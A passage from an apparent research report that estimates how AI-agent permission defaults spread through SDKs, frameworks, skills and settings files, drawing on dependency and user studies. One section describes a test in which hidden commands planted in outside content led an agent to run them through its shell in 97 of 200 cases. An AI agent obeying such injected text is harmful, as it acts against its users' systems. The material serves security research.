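Far more deployments depend on some upstream authors than on others. Guo and colleagues extracted the declared dependencies of their 8,060 MCP servers and found that the same few libraries recurred within each programming language. Python servers often used pydantic and TypeScript servers often used zod, both of which check that data has the expected form. Java servers overwhelmingly used the Spring framework. JavaScript and Python together accounted for more than 93% of the servers.

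The Java finding concerns only the 126 servers (1.6%) that used Java, while a flaw in a popular JavaScript or Python library could reach thousands. The study is better evidence about flaws than about permissions. A bug in zod could affect every server that uses the vulnerable part of it, but zod has no setting for whether an agent should ask before deleting a file. SDKs and agent frameworks are the relevant libraries for permission defaults. Their use is also concentrated, since 81.1% of the MCP applications that Majeed and colleagues studied used an official SDK.

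Suppose 8,000 servers rely on 40 libraries, 200 servers to each, and every library has a one-in-ten chance this year of shipping a default that is too permissive. On average, 800 servers will receive one. If all 8,000 rely on a single library with the same chance, the average is still 800, but there is a one-in-ten chance that every server receives the bad default and a nine-in-ten chance that none does. Relying on a single library also means that one maintainer could correct the default for everyone.

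Hosting companies can have the same kind of influence. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) examined 179 remote endpoints from two registries and found that authentication depended largely on the hosting platform, not on how each operator had configured the server. Among servers on commercial platforms, 95% enforced OAuth at the platform's gateway, a shared protective default that a researcher looking only at package dependencies would miss. Padilla found almost the reverse, but the difference in samples may explain much of this, since Padilla could fully test only servers that let the scanner in.

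### Choosing a count and stating its range

The best count is the one closest to a running copy of the software that contains the default. For a host application, this is usually the number of users; for remote MCP servers, the number that answered a scan; and for a skill, the number of copies, including duplicates. Download counts are useful only when nothing better is available. Each count needs a date and a unit, and adding counts from sources that may list the same thing risks double counting.

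The count is then best reported as two numbers. The lower is what somebody has directly confirmed, and the higher is the broadest count that doesn't knowingly include the same deployment twice. For internet-facing MCP servers in mid-2026, the range would be 640 to about 21,000. This range excludes local servers, and the true number of public servers could exceed 21,000 because Censys cannot find them all. When the two numbers are this far apart, carrying both through the calculation is better than averaging them.

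## Tracing a default through layers of dependencies

After estimating *N*, a researcher finds the inherited share, *q*, by following the default from its author through each layer that could have replaced it. The closest large studies trace vulnerabilities through npm and Maven. They provide a method and some useful numbers, but a few of those numbers would be misleading if applied directly to permissions.

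### Known vulnerabilities in npm

Robinson and colleagues drew 1.5 million packages at random from the 3,946,361 that npm held on 5 September 2023. They discarded about 400,000 that had left the registry or were only stubs, which left 1,077,946. For each one, they took the version that npm would normally install, obtained its full dependency tree from Google's deps.dev service, and checked everything in the tree against two public vulnerability databases.

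About 61% of the packages depended on at least one other, and 21.6% (232,836) had a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependency network. Robinson and colleagues counted 2,150,104 cases of a vulnerability appearing in a package's network, but only 1,515 different vulnerabilities. Seven of them made up a quarter of the cases, and 23 made up half.

If permission defaults are similarly concentrated, a researcher could learn a lot from a handful of frameworks and SDKs. But repairing defaults would differ from repairing vulnerabilities. If maintainers fixed the 20 most frequent vulnerabilities, 47% of the cases would disappear, but only 16% of the affected packages would be free of known vulnerabilities, because the rest have inherited others. An agent may likewise contain three libraries with different defaults for shell commands, but only one setting takes effect when it tries to run a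 command.

Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their count may overstate exposure, since a package can include vulnerable code without ever running it.

### Reachable vulnerabilities in Maven

The overstatement can be very large. In *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023) collected 1,306 security reports and about 3 million package versions that some 200,000 Java projects released between September 2021 and September 2022. They then counted the affected versions in four ways.

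| What counts as affected | Direct dependencies only | All dependencies |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A dependency has a known vulnerability | 369,000 | about 1.2 million (40%) |
| The package can reach the vulnerable code | about 7,600 | about 14,100 (0.5%) |

The second row measures reachability, which is whether a program can execute the code in question. Mir and colleagues measured this using call graphs. A call graph maps a program's functions, with an arrow from each function to every function it might call.

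They first looked up the source-code change that fixed each vulnerability and marked the functions it changed as vulnerable. They then built a call graph for each package together with all its dependencies. Starting from the package's own functions, they followed the calls outward, nearest functions first, and counted the package as affected if any path led to a vulnerable function. This took about two months on a server with two 64-core processors.

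In the earlier example of application A, toolkit B and library C, suppose C's date-reading function has a flaw. If A calls a function in B that calls the date reader, A can reach the flaw. If A uses only B's message formatter, which never calls the date reader directly or indirectly, A has the vulnerable package installed but can't run the vulnerable part. A count of packages that depend on C would include A in both cases.

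Programs tend to use only a little of each library, and a flaw is usually in one or a few functions. In an earlier study that Mir and colleagues cite, 60% of Java libraries had at most 2% of their public functions called by other projects. Each further link in the dependency chain is another point where calls may bypass the flawed function. Direct dependencies accounted for 56% of the package versions that could reach a vulnerability, and dependencies down to the third level accounted for 94%.

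Ranking vulnerabilities by the number of dependent packages can also put them in the wrong order. A vulnerability in netty-codec-http, a networking library, was present in the dependencies of 142,177 package versions, but only 90 could reach it. One in dom4j, which processes XML files, was present in the dependencies of 47,820, and 1,438 could reach it.

The gap varies between ecosystems. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) describes a similar check on 12 popular Go projects, after which 31 of 121 reported vulnerabilities (26%) remained. This share is only loosely comparable to the Maven figures, which count package versions rather than reports within a few projects. *SCARVA* (2026) cites a tool, VulTracer, that removes 94% of the false alarms from npm's audit command.

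A call graph can include calls that never happen and miss calls that do. Mir and colleagues chose settings that include any call that could conceivably happen, so some of their paths may not exist in practice. They also didn't check whether a program would ever supply the input that triggers the flaw. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) compares "not reachable" verdicts for Python programs with what happened when the programs ran. The missed calls included those in which the program stores a function as a value and calls it later.

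Permission code often works this way. Anthropic's Agent SDK, for instance, calls an approval function that the developer passes to it. A researcher who relied only on a call graph might conclude that the approval function never runs, when it runs before many of the agent's actions.

### Why a default does not need an unusual path

Applying the Maven figure of under 1% to a permission default would badly understate its reach. A default takes effect whenever the agent attempts the action it governs, while a vulnerability does harm only if the program reaches a particular function, often with particular input. If B uses C's permission check for every tool call, every tool call in A depends on that check.

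A researcher should count a deployment in *N* only if the running program uses the component that makes the decision and the agent can attempt the action. A package installed only for testing supplies no default to the finished agent. A default about deleting files has no effect in an agent that can't delete them, and AI SDK's automatic execution matters only to agents with at least one tool that has an `execute` function.

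Defaults can determine whether vulnerable code runs. *SCARVA* describes MongoDB, a database program that contains vulnerable code from the compression library Brotli. A call graph shows that MongoDB can reach this code, but MongoDB never selects it under the default configuration. Applying the Maven method without checking settings would count a default installation as exposed.

### Multiplying the replacement rates

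Suppose that a default passes through *k* layers, each of which could set the same permission. The first layer replaces it in a share *s*₁ of deployments, so a share 1 − *s*₁ still has the original. The second layer replaces it in a share *s*₂ of those, which leaves (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂). After all *k* layers, the inherited share is

*q* = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₖ)

Imagine 10,000 deployments that contain an SDK. The framework, the host application and the user each replace the SDK's default 20% of the time. The original default remains in 8,000 deployments after the framework, 6,400 after the application and 5,120 after the user. The inherited share is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. Adding the three replacement rates would overcount the changes and give an inherited share of only 40%, because some deployments would be counted more than once, such as those where the user changes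 a setting that the framework had already changed.

The 20% is an invented figure, and the answer is quite sensitive to it:

| Replacement rate at each layer | One layer | Three layers | Five layers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 5% | 95.0% | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 51.2% | 32.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 3.1% |

Dependency depth is the wrong value for *k*, because only layers that can set the permission need a term in the formula. A package that just passes a setting along has a replacement rate of zero and leaves *q* unchanged. Robinson and colleagues found that, among packages affected by the most common vulnerability, dependencies were most numerous four to six levels down. Most packages at those levels have nothing to do with permissions.

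The rates also have to describe deployments, although products are usually easier to count. If 20 of the 100 applications built on a framework replace its default, the rate is 20% of applications. But if those 20 have 70% of the users, the formula should use a rate of about 70%.

An application that explicitly sets a value counts as having replaced the default, even if the two values are the same, so the share of deployments that behave as the original author chose can be larger than *q*. The formula is easiest to apply to a setting with a single value, such as a starting mode. In a program that pools its rules, such as Claude Code, a layer replaces an inherited approval by adding an "ask" or "deny" rule that takes precedence over it.

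### When the layers' choices are related

The formula is exact if each rate covers only deployments where the original default has survived so far. Researchers are more likely to have the share of all frameworks, or of all users, that set their own value. Using those shares in the formula is safe only if the choice at one layer is independent of the choice at the next.

That seems doubtful. Suppose half of all deployments belong to cautious organisations in which each of three layers replaces the default 40% of the time, and the other half belong to people who never change anything. The average rate at each layer is still 20%. The original default survives in 21.6% of the cautious half and all of the other half, so *q* is 60.8% instead of 51.2%. It is higher because some of the cautious organisations' changes replace settings that they had already replaced.

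Choices can also be related in the opposite direction. An application developer may add an approval gate because the framework lacks one, and not add one when the framework already has it. The share of deployments that still inherit the default is 40% if replacements at the three layers never fall on the same deployment, and 80% if they always do.

So if three rates are each 20% and we don't know how they are related, *q* could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. In general, the lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the rates (or zero, if that is negative), and the upper limit is 1 minus the largest rate. Measuring each layer's rate only among deployments that still have the original setting would remove the uncertainty, but this requires data that links the layers of each deployment.

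Many deployments can also depend on one person's decision. Suppose that every copy of an SDK reaches its users through the same framework and the same application. The framework's developer and the application's developer each have a 20% chance of replacing the default, and 20% of users then replace it individually. There is a 64% chance that neither developer replaces the default, in which case 80% of deployments inherit it, and a 36% chance that at least one does, in which case none do. The average inherited share is still 51.2%, but the actual share is either 80% or zero. When a few products dominate, it's better to look up what each of them does than to use an average rate.

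### Copies outside the dependency graph

A dependency graph contains only declared dependencies. When a developer forks a framework (copies its whole repository and develops the copy separately), the fork inherits the framework's permission defaults, but the graph may not link it to the original. The same is true when someone starts a project from a template that includes a settings file.

Copying files between projects is common and poorly documented. In *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) examined a 0.1% sample of the changes recorded in World of Code, an archive of open-source projects, and found 690,500 cases of such copying. Developers recorded where the file came from in only 4.3% of cases, and which version they had copied in 2.0%. The median source was 155 days old, so a default may already be out of date when it is copied.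 The method finds only identical files, so it misses copies that somebody edited first.

He and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that dependency analysis can detect only 2.43% of reuse by copying. Even in npm, another study they cite found 6,292 packages that contain an undeclared copy of another package. For permission defaults, a fork or template needs its own *N* and replacement rates because its deployments don't appear among the original's dependents.

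Skills spread mainly by copying, and the links between copies would not appear in a dependency graph. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the edit history of the skill files in GitSkills to date 2,193,119 adoptions, each a case of a GitHub repository acquiring a skill. One skill, web-design-guidelines, reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copies.

Repositories mostly copied whole catalogues of skills, and a few repositories were the source of almost all copies. Their choices are therefore correlated, since anyone who takes a catalogue also takes every `allowed-tools` pre-approval in it, probably without looking at each one. However, where an installation tool had recorded a skill's true source, Seddik's method identified the same source only 26.7% of the time, because it usually credits a catalogue. The results therefore show where people get their skills, but are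 much weaker evidence about who wrote the settings in them.

Riskier skills spread somewhat less widely. Seddik flagged skills that contained executable files, approved tools in advance, or told the agent to do something risky. These skills reached 28.6% of repositories, compared with 41.1% if they had been distributed at random. Because the flag combines three features, this difference doesn't show whether pre-approval itself discourages adoption.

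People who copy a skill tend to leave it alone. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) matched 3,709 skills in ordinary GitHub projects with originals in the registry skills.sh. About 70% were nearly word-for-word copies, and 53% of reused skills never changed after adoption. This suggests that people at this layer rarely replace the defaults they inherit. The matching probably exaggerates the effect, though, because it relied on a shared name and similar text and would have missed heavily rewritten skills.

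A search for identical files finds only some of the copies. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, searched 137,470 skills for redundant entries. Exact matching found 20,016. A detector that compared each skill's header, instructions and code separately found 81,427, about four times as many.

In one of their examples, the second author moved all 26 code blocks into other files and replaced most of the instructions with links, but kept the header's description and the original author's name. The `allowed-tools` field is in the same header, so a pre-approval could also survive such an extensive rewrite. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare that field, so their results don't show how often this happens.

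Settings files in repositories can also grant permissions. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 2,660 public repositories that contained at least two kinds of agent configuration. In 67 of them (2.5%), a settings file granted broad permission to run code, such as any Python program. In 101 (3.8%), a skill pre-approved tools just as broadly. That share was 3.7% in a separate group of 511 skill collections.

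These percentages measure the share of repositories that offer a broad permission to whoever copies them. They don't count the copies, because Kapner and colleagues removed the duplicates and derived copies they recognised. They also don't measure how often the permission takes effect, because Claude Code still applies any "ask" or "deny" rule to a tool that a skill has pre-approved.

Such a file is easy to misread. Kapner and colleagues first treated a blanket permission for `find`, a command that searches for files, as permission to run anything, because `find` can launch other programs. They withdrew 62 findings after learning from Anthropic's documentation that Claude Code doesn't automatically approve those uses of `find`.

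A copied file may also point to software that keeps changing. Among the repositories with MCP configuration, 24.5% named a server package without fixing its version. The next time the agent starts such a server, it may get a new release, along with that release's defaults, even though the configuration file hasn't changed. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 skills with a declared dependency also left at least one without a fixed version.

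### Threats that skills inherit from packages

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much of the experience with packages carries over to skills. The study analysed all 48,682 skills that the registry ClawHub held in March 2026. It focused on unintentional flaws, so it excluded malicious skills.

Only 3,188 skills had a list of dependencies that their scanner could use, and the scanner could work out exact versions for 3,128. About half of these, 1,555 skills, depended on a version with a known vulnerability. Robinson and colleagues included packages without dependencies in their 21.6% figure for npm, so it is better compared with the share of the whole ClawHub registry, which is 3.2%.

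In 78.3% of the affected skills, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. The median such vulnerability had been public for 676 days, and a fixed release almost always existed. In npm, by contrast, a package usually acquires a dependency before the flaw comes to light. (Liu and colleagues tracked changes in npm's dependency trees over time in *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees* (2022).) If skill authors treat agent SDKs as they treat other packages, some new deployments will start with defaults that the SDK's maintainers have already abandoned.

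Much of the problem came from copying. The Python command `pip freeze` lists every package installed on a machine with its exact version. Python skills pinned a vulnerable package version in 1,350 cases, and 1,158 of these came from `pip freeze` lists that five authors published with their skills. One author put the same 127-line list in 40 skills, which accounted for 1,092 of the cases. Counting these as 1,092 separate decisions about which version to use would overstate the number of decisions about a thousandfold.

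Six months later, Li and colleagues rechecked the affected skills that were still listed. Of the vulnerabilities whose status they could determine, 88.7% remained, and authors had upgraded or removed the dependency in only 1.7% of cases, even though 55% of these skills had a new release in the meantime. Authors may update a skill without touching its dependencies, so recent activity is poor evidence that a skill has picked up a corrected default.

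The reachability results resemble those from Maven. The researchers reviewed the 1,555 flagged skills by hand and found that input from an agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of them (3.0%). Three vulnerabilities accounted for 28 of the 47. Many of the others never used the vulnerable package, because their authors had declared it without importing it or needed it only for development.

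In the same review of 1,419 flagged cases, Li and colleagues found that 627 (44%) involved a package that the skill imported when it ran. A permission default takes effect only if the package that sets it is in use, but it doesn't need input to reach a particular faulty function. When adjusting a count of declared dependencies for a default in a shared library, 44% is therefore a better guide than 3%, which is far too low. Even 44% may be too low for an agent SDK, because the figure comes from ordinary Python and JavaScript packages, which developers may import less reliably.

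Flaws in the skills' own code were rarer but much easier to reach. Li and colleagues confirmed 315 skills in which input from the agent could run as a command. They attacked 22 flaws in skills' own code in an isolated test environment, and 21 of the attacks succeeded. None of their 14 attacks on vulnerable dependencies succeeded.

They then took 200 skills whose own code their scanner had flagged, and gave them to a working agent along with outside content containing a hidden command. The command ran in 97 cases. In 95 of these, the agent had put the command unprotected into its own command line, so the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) ran it before the skill started, whether or not the skill had a flaw.

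Li and colleagues repeated the 97 successful attacks with two versions of the agent's command tool. With the ordinary shell, 92 succeeded again. With a tool that passes arguments to a program as plain text, only 10 did, even though the skills were unchanged. One choice in the host application thus decided the outcome for most of the skills that ran inside it. Permission defaults have this broad effect, while a flaw buried in a dependency usually does not. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than production agents use, so the success rate of 97 in 200 is weak evidence about current products. However, the shell interprets a command the same way whichever model wrote it.

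## Measuring how often developers and users change a default

The formula for *q* needs a replacement rate, *s*, for each layer that can set the permission. Two layers usually involve many people making separate decisions: the developers who build applications on an SDK, and the people who deploy those applications. For each group, *s* is the number of people whose own setting now applies instead of the default, divided by the number who received the default, including those who never noticed it. Most published figures need some adjustment to fit this definition because they leave out people who changed nothing or count things that aren't really settings.

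The direction of each change also matters. Suppose a default requires approval before an agent runs commands, and 25% of deployments loosen it while 5% tighten it. Then *s* is 30% and the other 70% still inherit the default, but most of the deployments that changed it have less protection than the default provides.

### Developers who build on an SDK

The study of MCP applications by Majeed and colleagues is the best evidence on how often developers change a default. Because MCP prescribes no approval step, an application requests approval before acting only if someone has written code for it to do so.

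To find applications, the researchers ran 46 searches on GitHub, the last of them in June 2026. Some searches matched phrases such as "MCP client" in project descriptions, and others matched code that programs use to connect to a server. After removing duplicates, projects with fewer than ten stars, and very small projects, the researchers had 6,994 candidates.

Two researchers read a random sample of 68 candidates and found that only 21 were applications. The rest included servers, SDKs, documentation and a computer vision tutorial. They then had GPT-5 sort all the candidates by reading each project's README and most relevant files. It sorted 65 of the 68 sampled candidates correctly. It missed two of the 21 applications and did not mislabel anything else as an application. In the full set it found 1,727 applications, and a hand check of 30 of these confirmed 29. Removing the one mistake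 and three projects that were no longer available left 1,723.

In a second round, the researchers classified the applications' controls. They read 50 applications to develop a set of categories, then had two people separately label 29 of the 50. The labelers' agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. A cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, then applied the categories to all 1,723 applications, reading up to 20 files for each of two sets of questions. The researchers instructed it to record an approval gate only if the code clearly showed a step that blocked the tool call until the user answered. It could answer "unsure" if the evidence was weak. It did so at least once for 529 applications, and the researchers settled 471 of those by hand.

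Excluding "unsure" answers, the model's labels matched the human labels 98.3% of the time on the original 50 applications and 96.5% on 30 others. The 96.5% figure is the better guide because the categories came from the original 50.

Of the 1,714 applications that the researchers could classify, 81.1% used an official SDK and 37.2% (638) had an approval gate. 77.2% had what the researchers call an allowed list, which lets the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance. Once a tool is on, it runs without a prompt unless the application also has a gate. The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, was an allowed list and a log but no gate. Another 20.0% had neither a gate nor a list, so the model could call any tool on any connected server. Most of those kept a log, which might help someone work out afterwards what had happened.

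A missing gate matters more when tools can do more. Majeed and colleagues cite Stein's study of 177,436 MCP tools, in which tools that change something outside the program grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

### From 37% to a replacement rate

If the inherited default is to run tools without asking, 37.2% is a first estimate of how often application developers replace it. That figure covers all the applications, but a researcher studying an SDK's default needs the rate among the SDK's users. Majeed and colleagues report SDK use and approval gates separately and don't say how many applications had both.

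The totals still set limits. There were 1,386 applications with an official SDK, 324 without one, and 638 with a gate. If all 324 applications without an SDK had gates, that would leave 314 gates among the SDK users, or 23%. If none of the 324 did, all 638 gates would belong to SDK users, or 46%. So between about 23% and 46% of the SDK's users had a gate. (The totals differ by a few applications that the researchers couldn't classify, which hardly changes the range.)

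The count probably missed some gates, because the program that collected files for the model skipped folders of installed dependencies and cut each file off after 20,000 characters. Those could include gates supplied by an agent framework or gates near the end of a long file. Excluding framework gates would be correct when measuring what application developers do, since the framework's author, rather than the developer, would have replaced the default.

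The count also includes applications whose gate may be off when a user first opens them. The researchers looked for code that asks the user for permission, but for most applications they do not report whether that code is active from the start. One coding tool in the study, code-cli, starts in a mode that stops at each tool call. In an application that starts with its gate off, the developer has built a gate but left the SDK's default in force.

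Not every application would benefit from a gate, either. Of the applications, 68.7% were assistants for end users, 21.6% were tools for building or testing AI systems, and 9.7% were infrastructure, such as programs that pass messages between a host and its servers. Infrastructure developers might reasonably leave approval to the host. Estimating *s* for chat assistants therefore requires recomputing the rate for assistants alone.

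The largest problem is that 37.2% is a share of applications, and the study doesn't measure how many deployments each has. The sample also leaves out closed-source products, some of which have very many users. It would be sensible to check the starting behaviour of the 20 or so most widely used applications individually and use the study's rate only for the rest.

### Testing whether the SDK makes a difference

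The study can't show that developers leave out approval gates because the SDK doesn't supply one. Developers who wrote their own MCP code may have left out gates just as often.

The first step is to compare the two groups, which anyone could do now with the researchers' published data. Suppose 32% of SDK users and 60% of the others had gates, which would fit the published totals. The SDK might be making gates less common, perhaps because its ready-made function for calling a tool lets a developer finish the job without thinking about approval. But people who write their own client may simply be more careful or have larger teams. Programming language could also play a part. ChatMCP, the study's example of an application with its own client and a gate, is written in Dart, which isn't among the seven languages for which the study lists an official SDK, so its developer may have had no SDK to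 use.

A better comparison would match applications by purpose, language, size and starting date before comparing their gates. That would rule out some of these explanations, but the developers could still differ in how much they cared about safety.

A change to an SDK would provide stronger evidence. If the maintainers of the Python SDK released a version that blocked tools from running until the developer supplied an approval function, researchers could compare Python applications started shortly before and shortly after the release. Applications in a language whose SDK had not changed would show how much of any increase in approval checks would have happened anyway.

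The most convincing test would be an experiment. Researchers could ask developers to connect a chat program to a server that can delete files, and randomly give half of them the existing SDK and half a version that requires an approval function. They would then run the finished programs and count how many pause for a person's approval. Checking only that the function exists would not be enough, since some developers would probably write one that approves everything, much like the loop in OpenAI's sample code.

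### What users' settings show

The most useful figures on people who deploy agents come from Anthropic, because a vendor can see both the users who kept the defaults and those who changed them. In June 2026, when Claude Code still started in Manual mode, 49.5% of its active terminal users had created a rule by hand that let some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% had either used `bypassPermissions` mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`.

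The right figure for the replacement rate depends on which default is being measured. For the starting mode, *s* was at least 25% of sessions, and higher if some of the other sessions started in `acceptEdits` or another mode. The 62% is too high here because someone who clicked "don't ask again" for `npm test` still inherits the default for every other command. The 25% is a share of sessions, so the share of people would be lower if heavy users bypass permissions more often.

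Users also may not have chosen the mode in all of those sessions. At the time, Claude Code still accepted `bypassPermissions` from a repository's settings file, so whoever wrote that file may have set the mode for some of them.

Users also seem to replace the default more often as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without any individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share increased with use. A replacement rate measured in a product's first month would probably be too low a year later.

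Anthropic published the June figures in an announcement where it argued for making auto mode the default, and high rates of bypassing supported its case. The figures are still the closest thing available to a measurement of *s*, and outsiders have no comparable data.

### UpGuard's count of saved permissions

Outsiders can at least look at settings that people publish by accident. In January 2026, the cybersecurity company UpGuard (2026) reported on 18,470 `.claude/settings.local.json` files from public GitHub repositories. Developers normally keep this personal settings file out of shared code. UpGuard counted how many files contained each permission.

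| Saved rule | What it permits or blocks | Share of files |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Allow `find` | Searching for files | 29.0% |
| Allow `rm` | Deleting files | 22.2% |
| Allow `curl` | Downloading from or uploading to any address | 21.3% |
| Allow `git push` | Sending code to a remote repository | 19.7% |
| Allow Python | Running any Python script | 14.5% |
| Allow `bash` | Running any shell command | 2.6% |
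| Any deny rule | Blocking at least one action | 1.1% |

The company's press release had a more alarming headline, that one in five developers grant AI coding tools "unrestricted workstation access". UpGuard counted files rather than developers, and one person may have published files from several projects. The figures nearest to one in five are for permission to delete files, use `curl` and push code, each of which covers a single command. Permission to run any shell command, which is unrestricted, appeared in 2.6% of files. Permission to run any Python script, which is nearly as broad, appeared in 14.5%. UpGuard calls permission to run `find` dangerous because `find` can launch other programs, but Kapner and colleagues learned that Claude Code doesn't automatically approve those uses.

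These percentages are not replacement rates, because the count leaves out many people who kept the default. A person who never saved a permission would often have no such file. The count also over-represents people who publish files that most developers would exclude. It does show the direction of change among people who changed something, since many files permit risky commands and hardly any contain a deny rule. Deny rules are rare partly because Manual mode already asks before most commands, so a user who is content to be asked has little need for one. A few of these users may also keep their deny rules in another settings file.

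Claude Code may have suggested many of the broad rules itself. UpGuard reports that it offers to save a rule when someone repeats similar actions, and that the proposed rule can cover a command with any arguments. A user who wants to stop being asked to approve downloads from one site may accept a rule that covers every site. The breadth of the proposed rule is itself a default set by the vendor.

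### Why people loosen permissions

Repeated permission prompts are tiring. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. Another said that with a three-hour deadline they would read nothing and test the result afterwards.

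In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Over time, 33.6% had become less careful. But 22.4% refused blanket permissions and preferred to be asked each time, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights.

The respondents probably overstate how careful they are. They were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online forums, and they described their own behaviour. Anthropic tested behaviour directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replacing one permission prompt in each session with one for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own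 projects, which may have made them more careless, but Anthropic's users also approve 97% of the prompts they see.

A user who approves every prompt is still using the default. If the vendor tightened it, the change would reach that user but might not reach someone who had saved a permanent approval. The two therefore belong in different groups for estimating *q*, even though their agents may behave identically on an ordinary day.

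Salerno and colleagues warn vendors against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Some evidence suggests that people do have stable preferences when they have time to think. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data an imaginary assistant could share in various situations. Participants' choices were consistent within each kind of situation and often resembled other people's, and a model predicted them with 85.1% accuracy. But participants often granted too much or too little access, so an accurate prediction could still give the agent more than the task needed.

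### What people choose when they have to set a rule

Most users never decide on a permission policy. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an experiment that required some users to decide on one. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

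One group of participants approved or denied each action. In a second group, a model allowed eight of the actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The 35 people in the third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

Those 35 people set 140 rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of them, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. These choices suggest that *s* can depend strongly on the value a product starts with. If every category had started at "ask" and people had made the same choices, they would have replaced the default in 26 cases (19%). They would have replaced it in 130 cases (93%) if every category had started at "allow", and in 124 (89%) if every category had started at "never". Actual rates for "allow" and "never" would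 presumably be much lower, because ordinary software does not make people choose.

Participants who set rules blocked about 40% of the seven excess actions, compared with 60% for those who decided every action and 54% for those who had a model's help. After statistical adjustment, the rule-setters' blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who decided every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32 points. The gap between the rule-setters and the model-assisted group was less certain.

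Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in the rule-setting group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, so lax rules were not the main reason. Participants approved 67% of the excess actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything, and Yan's data don't show why. Setting private information to "never" would have blocked two excess actions and nothing that the tasks required, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

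The evidence is limited because the day was a simulation with nothing at stake, and the groups differed in several ways besides who wrote the rules. Yan also added people to the rule-setting group after random assignment. Excluding them left 16 people in that group but gave a similar result, with the rule-setters 25 points behind those who decided every action.

The preference for "ask" might also wear off. Participants in this group saw about 11 prompts in total, while a developer using a coding agent may see dozens or hundreds in a day. A developer who sincerely chose "ask" could be saving permanent approvals within a week.

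### Written rules that no setting enforces

Some people who want tighter control write it into CLAUDE.md, the project's file of instructions to the model. These instructions don't replace a permission default, because Claude Code's allow, ask and deny rules apply regardless of what the file says. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier in auto mode does read the file, but the classifier is itself a model and has to interpret the instructions. A researcher who counted such instructions as settings would overestimate *s* and how much people tighten permissions. Surveys can count both together. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5% of respondents said they constrained agents in advance, but the examples included both configuration, which software may enforce, and skills, which contain written instructions that software does not enforce.

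In many cases, no setting can enforce what the author wanted. A separate study, *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026), examined CLAUDE.md files from 481 public repositories. A program extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model classified 870 of these as security rules, then classified each rule by whether a built-in Claude Code control could enforce it without extra code.

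"Never run `npm publish`" passes this test because a deny rule can block exactly that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" fails because Claude Code's rules can match commands and file paths but can't check a commit's contents for passwords. Conditional rules raise a similar problem. To enforce a rule to publish only when preparing a release, the software would have to detect when a release is being prepared.

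The model found a matching control for 16.6% of the security rules. Two security practitioners then labelled 180 of the extracted passages without seeing the model's answers or each other's. The estimate fell to 4.4% when a control had to cover the whole rule, including its conditions and who must approve, and to 14.3% under one practitioner's looser reading. The practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 passages that both considered security rules, so most of the uncertainty comes from how strict the definition is. The extraction also missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that a practitioner read in full, and the missed rules may have matching controls more or less often than the extracted ones.

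Yan checked whether a suitable control existed, but not whether the repository's owner had switched it on, so even 4.4% is not the share of written rules that were in force. Some owners may also have enforced their rules in other ways, such as with a script that scans each commit for passwords.

The study suggests another reason loosening is so much more common than tightening. A user can save a broad approval with one click, but the product may offer no way to set a particular restriction.

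### Default effects in other human choices

Where no one has measured *s* directly, research on defaults in other areas can offer a rough guide. Psychologists and economists have compared people's choices when they must opt out of an option with their choices when they must opt in. In one well-known case, employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement savings plan if their employer enrolled them automatically.

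Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 comparisons of how often people chose an option when it was the default and when it was not, covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In choices between two options, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

That 27 is not a replacement rate, but it does constrain one. Suppose the options are "ask" and "allow". When "ask" is the default, the share of people who end up with it is 1 − *s*(ask), where *s*(ask) is the share who replace it. When "allow" is the default, the people who end up with "ask" are those who replaced "allow", a share *s*(allow). The default effect is the difference between the two:

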